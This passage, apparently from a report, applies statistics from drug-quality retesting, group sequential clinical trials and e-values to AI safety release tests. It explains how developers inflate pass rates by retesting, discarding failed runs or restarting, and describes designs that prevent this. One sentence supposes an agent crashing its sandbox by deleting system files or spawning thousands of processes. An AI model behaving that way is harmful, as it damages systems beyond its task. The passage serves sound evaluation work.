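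The FDA introduced the limit on retests because its inspectors had found companies testing repeatedly until they got a passing result, then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance".

If the investigation confirms the failing result, the company should reject the batch. If it neither explains nor confirms the result, the company must report every result, passing and failing, and weigh them all before deciding whether to release the batch. The FDA gives the example of a first result of 89.5, just below the limit of 90, followed by seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigation finds no laboratory error to explain the 89.5, but the manufacturing records are clean, the product has a good history, and the other tests agree with the retests. The company might reasonably conclude that the 89.5 did not reflect the batch, and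 release it.

The decision in that example is easier than most because the first result lies nearly ninety standard deviations below the average of the seven retests, which have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Ordinary measurement variation cannot produce that gap, so something else must have caused it, even if nobody knows what. Repeated runs of a safety test almost never differ by that much. If the 3% model fails 12 times in one run and 8 times in the next, the difference is ordinary variation and gives no reason to suspect that anything went wrong in the first run.

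### The objection that the court got its statistics wrong

*A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), published in the trade journal *BioPharm International*, sharply attacks both the ruling and the guidance. It concedes that testing into compliance is a fallacy but argues that the judge and the FDA used bad statistics to address a statistical abuse.

The argument is that if a company sets its range at two standard deviations either side of the average, about 5% of results from a perfectly good product will fall outside it. On this view, a company that gets a failing result should retest straight away, because a chance result has no cause for an investigation to find. It should calculate the number of retests from the known variability of the method. The arithmetic is correct, but Judge Wolin accepted that companies often cannot find the cause of a failing result, and required only a short laboratory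 review before the retests.

Judge Wolin did not set the rule, adopted by some companies, that seven passing results are needed to overcome one failure, though the critique also blames him for it. A footnote in his opinion cites an inspector's testimony that three passes out of four would not be enough, nor five out of six, "but possibly 7 of 8". The number has some statistical meaning, since seven passes in a row rule out, at a 5% error rate, a batch that would pass a single test less than about 65% of the time. But there's no reason for that to be the right standard for every product and test.

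The critique is stronger on averaging. If the sample is well mixed, all the results estimate the same quantity, and their average is a better estimate than any one of them. Wolin accepted this in principle but still distrusted the average of 89, 89 and 92. The distrust was justified, but for a different reason. An average exactly on the limit is weak evidence that the true value is inside it. The score rule has the same weakness. Suppose a batch's true strength is exactly at the limit and measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The batch passes its first test half the time. Barr's two retests and average would release about a fifth of the batches that failed, so 60% would pass in total, before any resampling.

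Averages can also hide failures concentrated in one place. Suppose a safety test has eight risk categories with 50 prompts each, and a model produces 8 harmful responses, all of them about weapons. The overall failure rate is 2%, which passes the score rule, but the rate for weapons is 16%. For the same reason, Wolin barred companies from averaging the results of tests for uneven tablets.

The treatment of outliers is the weakest part of the ruling. The critique compares it to forbidding geometry in the laboratory because the Pharmacopeia doesn't mention geometry. The FDA now gives a better reason for the same prohibition. An outlier test shows that a result is unusual but not why, so a company may use it to inform an investigation but not to invalidate a chemical result.

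The critique's most useful point is that a company has an incentive to find laboratory errors if that is the only way to escape a failing result. The FDA's enforcement letters support this point. *Lupin Limited* (2017), an FDA warning letter to an Indian manufacturer, reports that one plant invalidated 134 of 139 initial failures over two years and blamed the laboratory each time. In one case at another Lupin plant, staff guessed that an analyst had cleaned a piece of equipment badly. They tested new tablets and took the passing result as confirmation. RAPS's *FDA Warns Mylan Over Quality System Failures*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a similar letter to Mylan, which had invalidated 101 of 139 failures in six months. The FDA writes such letters to companies with serious problems, so these rates are not typical of the industry.

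In *Lupin Limited* (2019), FDA again complained that Lupin had closed investigations without identifying a cause and released batches on passing retests. This shows that requiring companies to name a cause accomplishes little unless somebody outside the laboratory checks whether the cause is real. The rule is still better than letting companies throw away failures with no excuse at all.

### Hard cases in AI testing

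Developers usually test AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps the agents' actions from affecting anything else. Suppose the server that hosts the sandboxes loses power and 30 of the 400 tasks end early. The developer can confirm the cause from the server's records, and it has nothing to do with the model. Drug laboratories measure a reference substance at intervals, and if those readings go wrong, they set aside all the data from the suspect period, good and bad. The developer should likewise repeat all 30 tasks, including any that the model had already completed safely.

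An agent may crash its own sandbox, for example by deleting system files or starting thousands of processes. A developer who discards every crashed task would then discard some of the agent's worst behaviour, so the developer has to find out why each sandbox crashed before setting the task aside.

A developer may also stop a run early because the results look wrong. FDA's *Fresenius Kabi Oncology Ltd* (2017) concerns a cancer-drug plant in India where analysts watched results appear on a screen and could abort the analysis when they saw a failing one. Inspectors counted about 248 aborted runs. The FDA replied that an unexpected result is not in itself a reason to abort, and that an automated analysis should run to the end. In RAPS's *FDA Warns Fresenius Kabi API Manufacturing Plant*, the company said that it had aborted the tests for technical reasons and that the ingredients met their specifications.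 A developer who sees nine failures by the 200th prompt, suspects a misconfigured server and stops the run is in the same position as the analysts. If the server is misconfigured, the developer can prove it after the run has finished.

Suppose next that a run fails and the developer, reading through the responses marked harmful, finds that the grader has counted refusals as harmful whenever they quote the user's request. The developer only looked because the score was bad, but the drug rule doesn't forbid this, since all its investigations begin with a bad result. To correct the error, the developer should regrade the saved responses, which are the equivalent of the laboratory's retained solutions, with a repaired grader. If the developer generated new responses instead, the score could change by chance as well as because of the repair.

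An outage with an innocent, well-documented cause can still bias a test. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of 360 easy prompts and 12% of 40 long, difficult ones. Its overall failure rate is 3%, and it has about a 15% chance of passing the score rule. Then the service slows down, and the 40 long prompts time out. If the developer scores only the remaining 360, the model's failure rate is 2%, and its chance of passing rises to 57%. This meets Wolin's condition for a new sample, which is evidence that the original one was unrepresentative. The developer should run the missing 40 prompts and add them to the 360 existing results.

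### Looking for faults only after a failure

A developer who looks for faults only after a failure will get biased results, even when every fault is real. This can happen within a single run. Suppose a model gives 12 harmful responses in 400. The grader misses four of them and wrongly marks four harmless responses as harmful, so it still reports 12. The model fails, and the developer checks the 12 marked responses by hand and removes the four false alarms. The count falls to 8, and the model passes. The true count is still 12, but nobody checked the other 388 responses, which include the four harmful ones the grader missed.

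The same thing happens between runs. With a again standing for the chance of passing one run, suppose that after each failure the developer searches for a fault and finds one, real but irrelevant to the score, in a share s of cases. The developer then sets the run aside and starts again with fresh prompts. The model's overall chance of passing, A, is the chance of passing at once plus the chance of failing, having the run set aside, and passing later:

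A = a + (1 − a) · s · A, which gives A = a / (1 − (1 − a) · s).

The table applies this to the 400-prompt test. The last two rows borrow the shares of failures that Mylan and Lupin invalidated.

| Share of failed runs set aside | 3% model, score rule | 2% model, certificate rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% | 8% |
| 73% (Mylan) | 39% | 14% |
| 96% (Lupin) | 83% | 54% |

If the developer searched passing runs for faults just as hard and set aside the same share of them, the equation would become A = (1 − s) · a + s · A, so A would equal a. Setting runs aside for faults would then take extra time but would not raise the model's chance of passing.

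The FDA's requirement that the fault caused the failure matters for the same reason. If a fault forces a failing score whatever the model does, setting aside the runs that contain it introduces no bias, because the model gets only the chance it would have had without the fault. Bias arises when developers set aside failed runs for faults that were present but did not cause the failure. A test that runs hundreds of prompts through servers, sandboxes and an AI grader will nearly always contain some small error, so a developer who looks hard enough after a failure can push s close to 100%.

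Drug laboratories partly avoid this because they check their instruments against reference substances in every analysis, whatever the result. An AI developer can do the same by writing down before the test which faults would invalidate a run, checking every run for them, and having someone who hasn't seen the score decide whether the run counts. The FDA also looked for a way to spot companies that invalidate too many failing results. It proposed and later revised a reporting programme, described in RAPS's *FDA's revised quality metrics plan praised*, in which manufacturers would have reported the share of failing results they had invalidated as one of four main measures of quality.

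## Planning the looks in advance: group sequential designs from clinical trials

Patients enrol in a clinical trial over months or years, and usually about half of them receive the treatment that turns out to be worse. If the results are convincing halfway through, continuing the trial gives more patients the worse treatment. Trial statisticians therefore needed a way to look at results early without raising the chance of a false conclusion.

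In an AI safety test, the reasons for looking early are cost and time, since there are no patients to protect. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) note that long inputs, images and AI graders are raising costs, and that some training projects produce hundreds of candidate models under tight deadlines. A developer can run 400 chat prompts cheaply, and probably all at once. Early looks matter more when each item is an agent task that takes hours, or when people grade the responses.

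In a group sequential design, testers decide in advance how often they will examine the results and how strict each look will be. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of regulators and drug companies, requires investigators to specify the number and timing of the looks and the stopping rules before the trial starts.

### How a plan keeps the overall error rate

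Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a simulated trial of two treatments that both succeed 30% of the time. About 41% of the way through, treatment had succeeded for 45 patients in one group and 29 in the other, a difference of 11 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.042. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the treatments are equally good.) At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but that was only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212. Investigators who stopped at the first p-value under 0.05 would have announced a difference that didn't exist.

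Five equally spaced looks at the 5% level give a 14% chance of a false conclusion, so each look has to be stricter. The simplest remedy is to split the 5% among the looks. As Bax and colleagues explain, the overall error rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates at each look, so five looks at 1% each keep it at or below 5%. This is stricter than necessary, because successive looks share data and their errors often coincide.

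To use that overlap, let Z_k be the difference between the treatments at look k, divided by its standard error. If the treatments are equally good, each Z_k averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. With equal batches of data, the correlation between Z_j and a later Z_k is √(j/k), so a computer can work out the chance of crossing any set of limits u_1, …, u_5. The plan must satisfy

P(|Z_k| ≥ u_k for at least one of the five looks) = 5%.

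This is one equation with five unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two best-known ways of choosing one. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data collected, which for five looks gives u_k = 2.04 × √(5/k).

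Haybittle had suggested a simpler rule in 1971, which Peto and colleagues took up in 1976. Investigators stop early only for a p-value under 0.001, and test at the usual 5% level at the end. The table gives the p-value threshold at each of five looks. The thresholds are two-sided, so a large difference in favour of either treatment counts.

| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Haybittle and Peto |
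|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Pocock's rule gives the best chance of stopping early, but it makes the final test stricter. A trial that runs to its last patient and finishes with a p-value of 0.03 fails under Pocock's rule, although it would have succeeded if investigators had tested the data only once, at the end. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes stopping at the first look very unlikely, but its final test is nearly as easy to pass as a single test.

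Haybittle and Peto's rule is the easiest to explain, but its overall error rate can slightly exceed 5%. Four early looks at 0.1% and a final one at 5% add up to at most 5.4%. *CONFIRM*, the protocol for a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab, uses the 0.1% threshold partly so that an early result will be convincing enough for other doctors to believe it and change their practice. It plans two early looks and a final test at 4%, which keeps the overall error rate below 5%.

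*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* compares the first two approaches on a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The O'Brien–Fleming plan needed 702 patients and the Pocock plan 838. Both use the hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the treatment slows the disease. After a third of the expected events (cases where the disease progressed or the patient died), the O'Brien–Fleming plan would have declared success only at a ratio of 0.52 or lower, and the Pocock plan at 0.70 or lower. Neither plan would have stopped for success. Despite its larger maximum size, the Pocock plan would have stopped at the second look, after 335 events, because the treatment was doing too little. The O'Brien–Fleming plan would have continued towards its full 393 events, because the ratio of 0.87 was just under its stopping limit of 0.88.

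### When the timing slips

These rules assume a set number of equally spaced looks, but a committee may meet when the trial has 53% of its data instead of 50%. In 1983 Lan and DeMets solved this with alpha spending functions. Investigators decide in advance how much of the 5% they will have used by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, they calculate the limit that brings the total used to the planned amount, given the looks already taken.

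Lan and DeMets gave one function that behaves much like O'Brien and Fleming's rule and another that behaves like Pocock's. If t is the share of the planned data collected so far and α the total error rate, they are

2 − 2Φ(z/√t) and α · ln(1 + (e − 1) · t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 when α is 5%. Both start at zero and reach 5% when t is 1. The first has spent about 0.001% of the 5% after a fifth of the data, 0.2% after two fifths, 1.1% after three fifths and 2.8% after four fifths. The second has spent 1.5%, 2.6%, 3.5% and 4.3% at the same points. If a look planned for t = 0.50 happens at 0.53, the first function makes 0.71% available instead of 0.56%, and nothing else in the plan needs to change.

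*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that investigators may change both the number and the timing of looks during the trial, provided they specified the spending function beforehand. The timing must not depend on the results, though, so the calculation doesn't cover a tester who sees a nearly significant difference and schedules an extra look for the next day. The function also needs a planned total, since t is a share of it.

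A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot after a stroke, used this method. Ciolino and colleagues report that its investigators planned looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of 690 patients. At the first look, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, so the trial stopped. By then 221 patients had joined, and including all of them barely changed the estimated benefit, from an odds ratio of 2.24 to 2.28.

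### Five looks at 80 prompts each

Suppose the developer splits the 400-prompt safety test into five batches of 80 and counts the total failures so far after each batch. The certificate rule is a one-sided test, so the p-value at each look is the chance that a model at the 2% limit would have that many failures or fewer.

No model can pass after 80 responses, because a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of zero failures. That chance falls to 3.9% after 160 responses and 0.8% after 240. A developer who passes the model at any look where the p-value is under 5%, without adjusting for repeated looks, would allow zero failures at 160 responses, one at 240, two at 320 and three at 400. This raises the error rate from 4.1%, for a single test at 400, to 9.3%. The increase is smaller than in the trial figures, as is usual with small counts.

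The published limits are for normally distributed data and need adjusting for small counts. For a one-sided test at 5%, Pocock's rule requires a p-value of about 1.7% or less at each of five looks. With these counts, its error rate is only 2.2%, less than half the 5% allowed. The developer can instead calculate the exact error rate over all five looks and raise the common cut-off as far as 5% permits, to about 4% at each look. O'Brien and Fleming's one-sided limits start at 0.005% and end at 4.0%. Three failures in 400 has a p-value of 4.1%, slightly over the last limit, but the developer can still allow it because the exact total error rate is then 4.6%.

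In the table, a dash means that no count is low enough to pass. The average numbers of responses assume that the test also stops at the first look where a pass is no longer possible.

| Plan | Failures allowed after 80, 160, 240, 320, 400 | Error rate | 1% model passes | Average responses, 1% model | Average responses, 3% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | –, –, –, –, 3 | 4.1% | 43% | 400 | 400 |
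| Five looks at 5% each | –, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9.3% | 53% | 266 | 170 |
| Pocock | –, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 4.9% | 34% | 246 | 138 |
| O'Brien and Fleming | –, –, 0, 1, 3 | 4.6% | 44% | 322 | 172 |
| Haybittle and Peto | –, –, –, –, 3 | 4.1% | 43% | 344 | 172 |

Pocock's plan lowers power by nine percentage points for a model with a true failure rate of 1%, and by twelve, from 86% to 74%, for a model with a rate of 0.5%. O'Brien and Fleming's plan raises power by a point here, because the single look left almost a percentage point of the allowed 5% unused and the early looks use some of it. With larger counts, there would be a small loss. Haybittle and Peto's rule never passes a model early, since even zero failures in 320 responses has a 0.16% chance at the limit, above the 0.1% the rule allows.

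On these numbers, the O'Brien–Fleming plan is the sensible choice for a release test, unless responses are so expensive that a developer would accept withholding safe models more often. Much of the saving in responses under every plan comes from ending tests of bad models early. Under the O'Brien–Fleming plan, testing the 3% model takes about 172 responses on average, compared with 322 for the 1% model.

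The batches must also resemble one another. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of the first 240 prompts and on 8% of the last 160, which cover harder subjects. Its overall failure rate is 3.5%, well above the limit, but 30% of the time it has no failures in the first 240 responses and passes at the third look. The developer can prevent this by shuffling the prompts before the test.

### Stopping because the test is hopeless

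Trials also stop for futility, when continuing is unlikely to show a benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a significant result at the end given the data so far and some assumption about the remaining patients. Ciolino and colleagues put the usual stopping point at a conditional power below 10% to 20%.

The chance of passing depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. Suppose a model on the O'Brien–Fleming plan has three failures after 160 responses. It can pass only if the remaining 240 contain none. The chance of that is 9% if its true failure rate is 1%, 30% if the rate is 0.5%, and about 1% if the rate is the observed 1.9%. A developer who planned the test expecting a 1% failure rate would normally stop. A rule to stop at that point would lower the chance of passing for a model with a 1% failure rate by 1.2 percentage points, from 44% to 43%.

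The SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke, shows how a futility rule works. The investigators planned to enroll 1,400 patients and take four early looks at the data. At each look, they would consider stopping if the p-value was above a set limit. The limit fell from 0.949 at the first look to 0.293 at the fourth, so stopping at an earlier look required a weaker result. They stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. Of the patients on intensive treatment, 20.5% had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% on standard treatment.

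Stopping for futility can't cause a false pass, because a model that the developer gives up on doesn't pass. Ignoring the futility rule doesn't raise the false-pass rate above its stated value either, provided the developer calculated the pass limits as if the rule didn't exist. Statisticians call such a rule nonbinding, and both the FDA and Ciolino and colleagues recommend it. Some designs instead use a binding rule, which allows looser pass limits because stopping early prevents some bad models from passing. A developer who continues past the futility limit in such a design raises the false-pass rate above its stated value.

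Clinical trials have a separate rule for stopping because of harm, and it is usually easier to meet than the rule for stopping because of benefit. The protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, for a study of chloroquine and other drugs, sets a limit of 2.37 standard errors for serious side effects at its first look, against 4.33 for a benefit. Its investigators don't need definitive proof of harm to stop. A safety test of an AI model can likewise require stronger evidence to pass a model early than to reject it early.

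### Who sees the interim results

In large trials, the company paying for the study normally doesn't see how the treatments compare while the trial is running. An independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no part in running the trial, sees those results, as does the statistician who prepares them. The committee tells the company only what it recommends, such as continuing or stopping.

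The reason, according to FDA's draft, is that investigators who learn that the early difference is small may take it as proof that the treatment doesn't work. They may enrol fewer patients, and patients may drop out, so the rest of the trial no longer measures what it set out to measure. Even a change of plan can reveal interim results. If the committee enlarges the trial by a published formula, anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from the new size to the interim result.

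A poor interim score doesn't affect a language model's later responses, but it may change how the developer behaves. A developer who knows that the model has three failures after 160 responses has a reason to question the grader, find fault with the servers or suggest a different set of remaining prompts. An outside evaluator could hold the counts and report only "continue", "passed" or "failed". The developer could still infer something about the counts, because on the O'Brien–Fleming plan, "continue" after 240 responses means that the model has between one and three failures.

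A committee also treats its limits as guidance and weighs other evidence. On an AI test, it might refuse to stop at 240 responses with no failures if the developer also needs results by risk category. With eight categories of equal size, stopping at 240 leaves 30 responses in each. At a 5% error rate, zero failures in 30 rules out only failure rates of about 9.5% or higher, compared with 5.8% for the full 50. FDA makes the same point about drug trials, noting that a trial stopped early for benefit has less information on side effects and on particular groups of patients.

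Early stopping also makes the published score look too good, since a test ends early only when the results are unusually good. The FDA asks for estimates that correct for this. In the running example, when the 1% model passes, its average reported failure rate is 0.55% with a single look at 400 responses and 0.45% under the O'Brien–Fleming plan. Most of the distortion therefore comes from reporting only the passes, and early looks add a little more.

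Readers need to know the plan to interpret a result. "No failures in 240 responses" has an error rate of 0.8% if the developer planned a single test of 240 prompts. If it was the third of five planned looks, the plan as a whole has an error rate of 4.6%. For clinical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline, includes an item on any interim analyses and the stopping guidelines.

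### Sequential testing of model benchmarks

Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research applied Pocock's approach to AI benchmarks. They used stored results for 206 models that process both images and text, on 14,400 test examples from six datasets. Their software starts with 100 examples from each dataset, adds more in batches, and after each batch checks whether the results justify stopping. One of its stopping rules, threshold crossing, is for release decisions and ends the test once a model's score is confidently above or below a set mark.

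The number of examples saved depends on how precise an answer the tester needs. Accepting an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way cut the number of examples by 80%. Stopping when further examples barely improved precision cut it by 44% and reduced precision by about 0.13 points. In a simulated decision to replace a model in service, where the new model had to be better by at least 2 points with 95% confidence, testing used 37% fewer examples on average.

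Sequential testing saves the fewest examples when the decision is close. The method typically needed every example to compare models less than 1.2 points apart, but usually saved at least 60% when they were more than 2 points apart. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirm this pattern in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. They add that testing in stages can take longer than running everything at once, and that the developer has to keep complete logs for others to reproduce the result. A developer with a deadline and plenty of computing power may therefore prefer one large test.

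Arviv and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed test of 1,200 examples. Of 1,000 pairs of models, the fixed test could separate 55% and the sequential test 76%. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the sequential test could use all 14,400 examples when a pair was close. But it does show that a small fixed test often can't tell two models apart.

Their method needs care when applied to a release threshold because it assumes independent examples, a fixed number of looks and roughly normal scores. Normality is a reasonable assumption for an average benchmark score but a poor one for rare failures. The test statistic divides by a standard error estimated from the data, and that estimate is zero if a model has no failures in its first 80 responses. At the first look, a developer who used the formula unchanged would pass a model whose true failure rate is at the 2% limit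 20% of the time. Exact binomial limits avoid this problem.

Arviv and colleagues also write that a user can stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. This is true if the user stops at a planned look and declares a pass only if the model has crossed its limit. It isn't true if the user continues testing past the last planned look.

### Runs outside the plan

Suppose the model finishes the O'Brien–Fleming plan with four failures in 400, one too many. The developer adds 80 prompts, sees no more failures, and points out that four in 480 would satisfy the certificate rule in a single test of that size. If the developer always does this, the error rate rises from 4.6% to 5.6%. The increase is small, but it puts the rate above the stated 5%, and the plan sets no limit on extra looks. FDA's draft does not cover unplanned changes to a trial.

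Discarding the results and starting the plan again is worse. As with any other rerun, each new attempt raises the error rate, which reaches about 21% after five attempts. The developer could have kept the option of a sixth look by planning it before the first batch, with slightly stricter limits at the other five.

The plan also doesn't cover a model that changes between looks. The calculations above assume one true failure rate, and the counts from successive looks can be added together because they come from the same model. If the developer retrains the model after the third look, the first 240 responses come from the old version, and adding new responses to them would measure neither version. Testing the new version under a new plan adds another full 5% allowance to whatever the old version used, unless the developer divided one allowance among the versions beforehand.

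## Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

A group sequential plan controls the error rate only at the planned looks at the data. A developer who wants to check the results after every response, or to extend a test beyond its planned length, needs a rule that controls the error rate no matter when the test stops. One such rule replaces the count of failures with a running score of the evidence that the model is safe. The score starts at 1, rises a little with each acceptable response and drops sharply with each harmful one. The model passes if the score reaches 20.

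Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, argue that telling researchers not to peek at their data has failed. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for a significant result before deciding whether to collect more data. They would rather give researchers tests that remain valid when they peek.

### Wald's two boundaries

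During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into the problem of when a test can stop early while working for a US government statistical group at Columbia University. The statistician Abraham Wald solved it and published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The government's wartime research office also issued the paper as a report, which a library catalogue marks "No longer restricted".

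Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two specific possibilities. For the safety test, let one be the limit, a 2% failure rate, and the other a rate the developer hopes for, say 0.5%. After each response, the developer calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 0.5% than at 2%. An acceptable response has a chance of 0.995 at the lower rate and 0.98 at the higher one, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A harmful response multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. After n responses with k failures, the evidence is

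E = 1.0153^(n − k) × 0.25^k.

The model passes when E reaches an upper boundary and fails when E falls to a lower one. Until then, the developer keeps testing. Wald put the boundaries at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the error rate and β is the accepted chance of failing a 0.5% model. With α at 5% and β at 10%, these are 18 and 0.105. The formulas are approximate because they assume that E lands exactly on a boundary, but E moves in jumps and usually overshoots. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.1, are slightly stricter and guarantee both error rates.

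With these boundaries, a model passes after 198 acceptable responses in a row, and each harmful response adds about 91 to the number of acceptable responses it needs. The model fails if its second harmful response comes within the first 32 responses, or its third within the first 125. The test takes about 200 responses on average to reach a decision on a model with a true harmful-response rate of 2%, and about 325 on a model with a rate of 0.5%, which passes about 94% of the time. A test with a fixed number of prompts and about the same error rates needs about 525.

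In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer responses on average at either of the two rates. The proof does not cover the rates in between. A model with a 1% rate takes somewhat over 400 responses on average, and a single test can run far longer because the method sets no maximum.

### Why a fair bet seldom reaches 20

The upper boundary works however often the developer checks the results. The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the model fails 2% of the time. If the claim is true, the next response multiplies the money on average by 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25, which is 1, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the true failure rate is higher, the average factor is below 1 (0.992 at a rate of 3%), so the same calculation covers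 every model at or above the limit.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with 1 unit, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. Suppose the gambler stops after reaching 20 units. Fair or unfavourable bets can't raise the average holding, so it is at most 1 when play stops. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible.

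Ville's inequality holds whether the developer checks after every response, stops because the budget has run out, or comes back a month later and continues. With a boundary of 20 on the evidence E, the chance that a 2% model ever passes is just under 5%, because E overshoots slightly, landing between 20 and about 20.3 when it crosses. By contrast, the certificate rule applied to a growing total is certain to pass such a model eventually.

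Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running sequence of e-values that keeps this property whenever one stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain that for complicated hypotheses, the gambler plays a separate game against each possibility the hypothesis allows and reports only the smallest holding. The safety test needs only one game. Its score is also a Bayes factor, which many Bayesian statisticians would use without any correction for stopping.

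### What the freedom costs

After 400 responses, a model with two failures has evidence of 26 and passes. A model with three failures has evidence of only 6.5 and does not pass, although it would under the certificate rule. The table compares the two rules, with the evidence rule applied after every response.

| True failure rate | Certificate rule, one look at 400 | Evidence reaches 20 within 400 responses | Evidence ever reaches 20 |
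|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 74% | 100% |
| 1% | 43% | 33% | 100% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 3.7% | just under 5% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The losses within 400 responses are close to those of Pocock's five-look plan, but the developer can keep testing past 400. A model with a true rate of 1% will then eventually pass, after about 2,550 responses on average. If the true rate is above about 1.1%, the evidence tends to fall as data accumulate, so a model at 1.5%, which is within the limit, has only about a 22% chance of ever passing.

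The cost depends on the rate the developer chose to bet on.

| Rate the developer bets on | Acceptable responses needed with no failures | Extra responses needed per failure | Failures allowed at 400 | Failures allowed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 149 | cannot recover | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 157 | 156 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 198 | 91 | 2 | 8 |
| 1% | 296 | 68 | 1 | 10 |
| Certificate rule, for comparison | 149 | – | 3 | 12 |

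If the model never fails, betting on a failure rate of 0% takes 149 responses, the same number a fixed test needs. But a single harmful response loses all the gambler's money. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. A developer who can't decide on a rate can split the starting stake among several rates, with shares fixed before the test, and add up the money from each.

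Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a much larger loss of efficiency for typical anytime-valid methods, which they say often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test. In one of their simulations, a fixed test had 90% power and a typical e-process with about the same maximum sample had 44%. Their alternative starts from a planned final test. At any moment, it computes the probability that this test will reject the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true for all the data still to come, and it stops when that probability is high enough. In the same simulation, it had 91% power with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's.

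On the safety test, the developer would set a maximum of 400 responses and pass the model early once it had at least a 95% chance of finishing with three or fewer failures, even if its true failure rate were 2%. The false-pass rate is then at most 4.1%/0.95, or 4.3%, and the power is at least as high as under the certificate rule. A model with no failures passes after 331 responses, compared with 198 under the evidence rule, and the developer may not continue past 400.

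For this test, the method is a betting method, although Holmes and Walker present it as an alternative to betting. The predicted chance starts at 4.1% and, for a model at the limit, stays the same on average with each new response. Dividing it by its starting value gives an e-process. Ramdas and Wang state that, among tests that stay valid at any stopping time, only e-process methods are admissible, meaning that no other method beats them outright. The large loss of power in the simulation therefore comes from betting without a planned end, and a developer who is sure of the maximum number of responses can avoid most of it.

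### Combining several runs

Suppose the model's first run has 12 failures in 400 responses. The evidence is then about 0.00002, and the model would need about 905 acceptable responses in a row to pass. If the developer discarded the run and restarted the evidence at 1, the model would need only 198, which makes discarding the run very tempting.

The developer may always continue from where the last run ended by multiplying the evidence from the two runs. If a first run of 400 prompts has three failures and a second run of 400 fresh prompts has two, the evidence is 6.5 × 26.4, or about 171, and the model passes. One run of 800 with five failures would give the same figure. Multiplication is valid only if the second run is a fair bet whatever happened in the first.

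When the runs may depend on one another, for example because they use the same prompts, the developer can average the e-values instead. Ramdas and colleagues note that a weighted average of e-values is still an e-value, even if they come from the same data, provided nobody chose the weights after seeing the results. In the example, the average is about 16, so the model doesn't pass. When the runs are independent, averaging wastes much of the evidence.

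The developer is not allowed to restart the test several times and keep the best run. With up to 400 fresh prompts in each run, a model at the 2% limit has a 17% chance of passing at least once in five runs and a 31% chance in ten. A developer who restarts after every harmful response is certain to eventually get the 198 acceptable responses in a row needed to pass. On average, this takes about 2,700 responses for a 2% model and about 14,000 for a 3% model.

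Within one unbroken run, the highest evidence value counts towards the decision because Ville's inequality covers the whole path. If the threshold is 20, a model whose evidence reached 20 and then fell to 15 has passed. But the running maximum is not an e-process, so the developer cannot validly multiply it by the evidence from a later run.

A developer who wants to be able to restart can divide the initial stake among the possible starts in advance. With five possible starts and an initial stake of 1, each start gets a fifth, and the model passes when the total reaches 20. For one start to pass the model by itself, its share must grow a hundredfold, which takes 304 acceptable responses in a row.

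### Showing that a dangerous ability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to dangerous abilities, counting each successful attempt at a harmful task as a "failure". They report that when the ability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. This is consistent with the example above, where 325 responses replace about 525.

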